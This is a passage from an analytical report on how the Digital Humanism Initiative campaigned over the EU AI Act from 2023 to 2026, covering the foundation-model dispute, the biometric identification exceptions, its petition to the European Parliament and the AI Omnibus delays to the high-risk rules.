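One would not expect an economic declaration to contain a foreign ministry's language on human rights, and the governments had changed since 2021. But Andrej Babiš, who signed for Czechia in Bratislava, was also prime minister when his foreign minister signed in Poysdorf. The leaders could have raised human rights in the part of the declaration on regulation, where they called for a "competitiveness check across all EU policy areas" but did not propose a similar check for human rights. Their support for the Digital Omnibus was a more definite position on EU digital law than anything in the three governments' 2022 note on digital humanism.

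## The initiative's campaigns for the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Austrian, Czech and Slovak governments, the Digital Humanism Initiative made requests about the AI Act. In late 2023 it asked the negotiators to keep binding rules for the most capable AI models, and from 2025 it asked the EU to apply the finished law on schedule. Both requests were specific enough to compare with what happened next.

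### The dispute over foundation models

By November 2023 the trilogue had stalled over foundation models, as people then called general-purpose AI models. In June the Parliament had voted for binding duties on their developers. France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in November. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, because the risks come from those and not from the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models can do and where they fail, with no penalties at first. France and Germany also had promising developers of their own, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

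The initiative announced its response, the *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), around 1 December. The signatories compared the Act to the laws that had made food, medicine and aeroplanes safer. They warned that "some Member States" were about to make the rules for foundation models "totally unenforceable", leaving self-regulation by a few powerful companies as the only alternative. They argued that self-regulation had failed with social media and would fail with AI "for the same reasons".

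They did not say what those reasons were, and the social media analogy does not address the three governments' main point. A social media company runs its own product, while a model developer often supplies other firms, which would still have had to obey the Act's high-risk rules. The usual reply, which is a better argument than the analogy, was that a small firm using someone else's model cannot repair faults inside it, or even examine them properly, so some duties must fall on the developer.

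The signatories included Helga Nowotny, Moshe Vardi, Clara Neppel and Joseph Sifakis, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Elly Plooij-van Gorsel, a former vice-president of the European Parliament, also signed. Most of the few hundred others were academics or private citizens, many of them Austrian. The initiative kept the list open after the negotiations ended, so its length does not show how much support the statement had while it could still affect them.

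In its call for signatures, the Digital Humanism Initiative warned that the negotiators had to finish by the end of the year. They reached a deal late on 8 December, about a week after the announcement.

The deal gave the initiative most of what it wanted. Developers must document their models, summarise their training data and adopt a copyright policy, though some of these duties are relaxed for open-source models. Developers of models that carry systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The three governments got lighter duties for most models, and codes of practice that developers can use to show that they comply. But the duties are binding, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

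The initiative was less precise about which text it supported. The signatories of its statement endorsed the Act "as proposed by the European Commission and supported by the European Parliament", but these were two different texts. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for foundation models, so adopting it as written would have been even easier on their developers than the plan from France, Germany and Italy. The rest of the statement makes clear that the initiative wanted the Parliament's rules.

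### "Contributions like ours"

On 12 December the initiative added an update to its statement, calling the deal a success that civil-society contributions "like ours" had helped achieve by counterbalancing corporate lobbying. This claim is fairly modest, since the initiative shares the credit with civil society as a whole.

The timing supports the claim, as does the match between the request and the result. The initiative also had a possible route to the negotiators, because Brando Benifei, who negotiated for the Parliament, had attended the 2022 Brussels workshop.

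The case against the statement having influenced the compromise is stronger. By the time the initiative issued it, the Parliament had been demanding binding duties since June, and the negotiators had been discussing stricter rules for the most powerful models since October. Many researchers and campaign groups wanted the same thing. The initiative offered no draft wording for the compromise and does not name any negotiator it persuaded. Its statement may have encouraged the Parliament's team to hold out, but there is no evidence that the team was about to give way.

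### Facial recognition in public places

The initiative liked the deal less after a consolidated text leaked in late January 2024. It objected to the rules on real-time remote biometric identification, in which police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. The Act bans police from using it in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes.

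The Act lets either a judge or an independent administrative authority approve each use. The initiative objected to the second option because it feared that a government could put pressure on an authority that was independent only on paper. It also objected to national agencies enforcing the rules under national law, because some member states had "questionable records". These worries are reasonable, because a government that appoints the authority's head could in effect authorise its own surveillance.

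However, both features were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the initiative had endorsed about eight weeks earlier. The Parliament had voted to ban the practice without exceptions. The initiative had therefore endorsed two incompatible positions on this question, and it objected only after the negotiations had ended. It cited "unconfirmed rumours" that the member states had pushed for the exceptions. Their support was already on record, since the Council's 2022 position had kept the exceptions.

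The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February, and both features remain in the Act. The initiative had expected this, and quoted Benjamin Franklin, who consented to the US Constitution "because I expect no better".

### From open letter to petition

The second campaign began in February 2025 with an open letter defending the AI Act and two other EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties for online platforms on matters such as illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains the largest technology companies. The signatories believed that American political and corporate power threatened all three laws. As reproduced in the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025* (2025), the letter called for full enforcement of the DSA and the DMA, and for the AI Act to proceed "forcefully" towards "full implementation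 in 2026".

That date was slightly wrong from the start, because under the original timetable the rules for AI inside regulated products did not apply until August 2027. The signatories also wanted the EU to carry out the proposals for integration and investment in the Letta and Draghi reports. Supporters of looser AI rules later took some of their best arguments from Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness.

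The page lists 409 signatures, but the number of signatories is slightly lower because several people appear twice and one entry is "test test". The signatories include Virginia Dignum, Sabine Köszegi and Mark Coeckelbergh, all members of the EU's former High-Level Expert Group. Two others described themselves as retired Commission staff.

The initiative turned the letter into Petition 0710/2025 to the European Parliament. According to EPRS (2025), the Parliament's research service, the Petitions Committee first decides whether a petition is admissible, mainly based on whether its subject falls within the EU's activities. It then examines the petition and may invite the petitioner to speak, ask the Commission for information and pass the matter to other committees. A petition can therefore give a small organisation a public hearing and an official answer. But the committee cannot amend a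 law, and an open petition does not stop the Commission from proposing one.

A petition is therefore easy to get admitted, but the committee does disregard general comments on EU policy, according to *Exercising one's right to petition the European Parliament*, a guide from Guichet.lu, Luxembourg's public information service. The committee's handling of the initiative's petition was not unusual. The Union of European Federalists (UEF, 2025) reported that the committee had accepted its petition on treaty reform, asked the Commission to look into it and referred it to another committee.

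### What the committee decided

The committee declared the initiative's petition admissible on 2 July 2025, and Erich Prem presented it on 16 July. The European Ombudsman's *This week in the Committee on Petitions* (2025) lists the petition for discussion that day with the petitioner present.

The initiative's accounts of the result vary. Its *Written response to our petition by the European Commission* reports that the political parties unanimously supported the petition and that the committee forwarded it to the international trade and internal market committees. *In Defense of Dignity and Independence*, its September 2025 statement on American pressure, says the decision was to "keep the petition open". In July 2026, George Metakides of the Digital Enlightenment Forum told a summer school in Vienna that the committee had "decided unanimously in favour".

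These versions can all describe the same meeting. "Unanimous support" could mean that every group spoke kindly of the petition and nobody wanted to close it, not that the committee voted for full implementation in 2026. The agenda scheduled votes on a disability strategy and the budget, and listed this petition separately for discussion. The European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025), the committee's official paper on the petition, records its admissibility and the request to the Commission, but neither a vote nor a referral. The referral to the internal market committee is plausible and would have been useful, because that committee had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, but it could still have ignored the petition.

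The Commission sent a friendly reply on 8 September. It agreed that complaints of censorship under the DSA were "misguided and misleading", thanked the petitioners for their support and invited them to help with enforcement through their research. It could point to action on the DSA and the DMA, including 14 open DSA proceedings and the DMA decisions against Apple and Meta, which it had taken in April, before the hearing.

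The Commission was more careful about the AI Act. It promised "smooth and effective implementation" and said its commitment to the law's goals was unchanged. It mentioned the bans already in force and the rules for general-purpose models, but not the August 2026 deadline for most of the high-risk rules, which the petition had asked about. The omission suggests that officials may not have expected to keep that deadline.

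The initiative called the reply "diplomatic but positive". A week before the reply arrived, it had argued in its September statement that the open petition gave civil society a "legal and political means" to object if the EU backed down.

### The AI Omnibus

The idea of delaying the Act predated the hearing. A footnote in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from the digital rights network EDRi, cites a news report of 4 June 2025 that Poland, then chairing the Council, had suggested pausing the Act. The Commission announced that it would present its plans on 19 November. Before seeing them, the Digital Humanism Initiative warned in *Good News and Alarming News* against "watering down and postponing" the Act. It had already contacted the Petitions Committee and MEPs from other committees, and was preparing to act with other organisations.

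The Commission published the proposal as planned, according to *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The Parliament and the Council instead made those latest dates the fixed start dates. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's adoption of the AI Omnibus in June 2026, but the Parliament's implementation timeline gives 29 May as the date both institutions adopted it. The law was in force by the end of July.

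The petition failed on its main demand for the AI Act, but much of the timetable remained in place. The dates below come from that timeline and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Most other rules, including most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
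| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The best argument for the delay is that the standards were late. A high-risk system that follows the EU's harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Many member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Had the high-risk rules applied in August 2026, a firm selling recruitment software would have had to work out for itself what counts as adequate data quality or human oversight, and might have guessed wrong. The initiative's reply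 to deregulators, that rules do not hinder innovation, does not address this problem.

Veth, of the consultancy Publyon, describes a letter in which large European companies called the rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and asked for a two-year pause. Raposo, a legal scholar, also thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, but she finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and believes they have only given Brussels more time.

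Opponents of the delay had a good argument too. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new date have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A private employer that buys a CV filter in November 2027 can therefore keep using it, unmodified, for years without the Act's high-risk safeguards, so for job applicants the delay can last far longer than sixteen months. Under the original dates, the filter would have had to comply.

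### Many letters with the same demand

The initiative was one of many organisations defending the Act's timetable. On 9 July 2025, a week before Prem's presentation, 43 associations, including EDRi and the consumer organisation BEUC, wrote to three commissioners. According to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, they asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act and said they saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary. In November, 127 organisations signed another letter against the Commission's plans. WeMove Europe's *Keep Big Tech Accountable!* (2026) asked the public to support "full enforcement and timelines" for the AI Act, including the high-risk rules. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, a coalition called on the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus altogether. Amnesty International and eight other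 groups repeated the call after negotiators agreed the final text on 7 May 2026.

The associations' July letter was better targeted than the initiative's petition. It went to the commissioners who would decide on a proposal, and it focused on one law and one threat. The petition covered three laws, international cooperation and investment policy, and went to a committee that could not decide on any of them. The petition did lead to a public hearing and a written answer. None of these campaigns achieved its aim on the high-risk dates.

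Preference attainment gives a rough idea of who did better. The initiative wanted the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to apply from August 2026, while the pause the companies sought would have delayed them until August 2028. The EU chose December 2027, sixteen months after the initiative's preferred date and eight months before the companies'. The rules for general-purpose models kept the date the initiative wanted, two years earlier than the companies wanted. Timing alone could explain the result on general-purpose models, because the companies wrote in the summer of 2025 and the EU could hardly have proposed and adopted an amendment before those rules were due on 2 August.

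The campaigns may have prevented something worse, such as a longer delay or weaker duties. Legislators shortened the extra time the Commission had proposed for marking AI-generated content, and they added new bans. Campaigners may deserve part of the credit, but we can't determine the initiative's share because many larger groups were campaigning on the same law.

The initiative lists its counter-response to the Commission under 1 June 2026, nearly nine months after the reply. It says the document takes account of the political pressure on the Commission and the Parliament while "pointing out the areas where our concerns persist". If the initiative sent the document around that date, the negotiators had already settled the Omnibus. Metakides still rated the prospects for the AI Act as "good" in his July slides, after the EU had adopted the delay that the petition was meant to prevent.

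### The MEPs' talks

The initiative was more successful at attracting politicians to its events. In January 2026 it announced Polis Digitalis, a series of online talks with policymakers. *DIGHUM lectures* (2026), published by bidt, a Bavarian research institute that co-hosts the lectures, lists the aims as discussing policy, raising public awareness and, "when deemed suitable", formulating proposals. A journalist from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* interviewed the first guest, Benifei, on 10 February. Benifei by then chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, and the Omnibus was still under negotiation.

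The interview gave the initiative access to someone who knew the Act in detail. But Benifei had negotiated the original law and had little need for the initiative to explain why it mattered. An interview also mainly lets an audience hear from a politician, and the announcement mentions no amendment that the hosts wanted him to support.

The Digital Humanism Initiative also lists a talk on 10 November by Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Omnibus. By then the new dates had been law for more than three months, and the chance to lobby him on them in the spring had passed.
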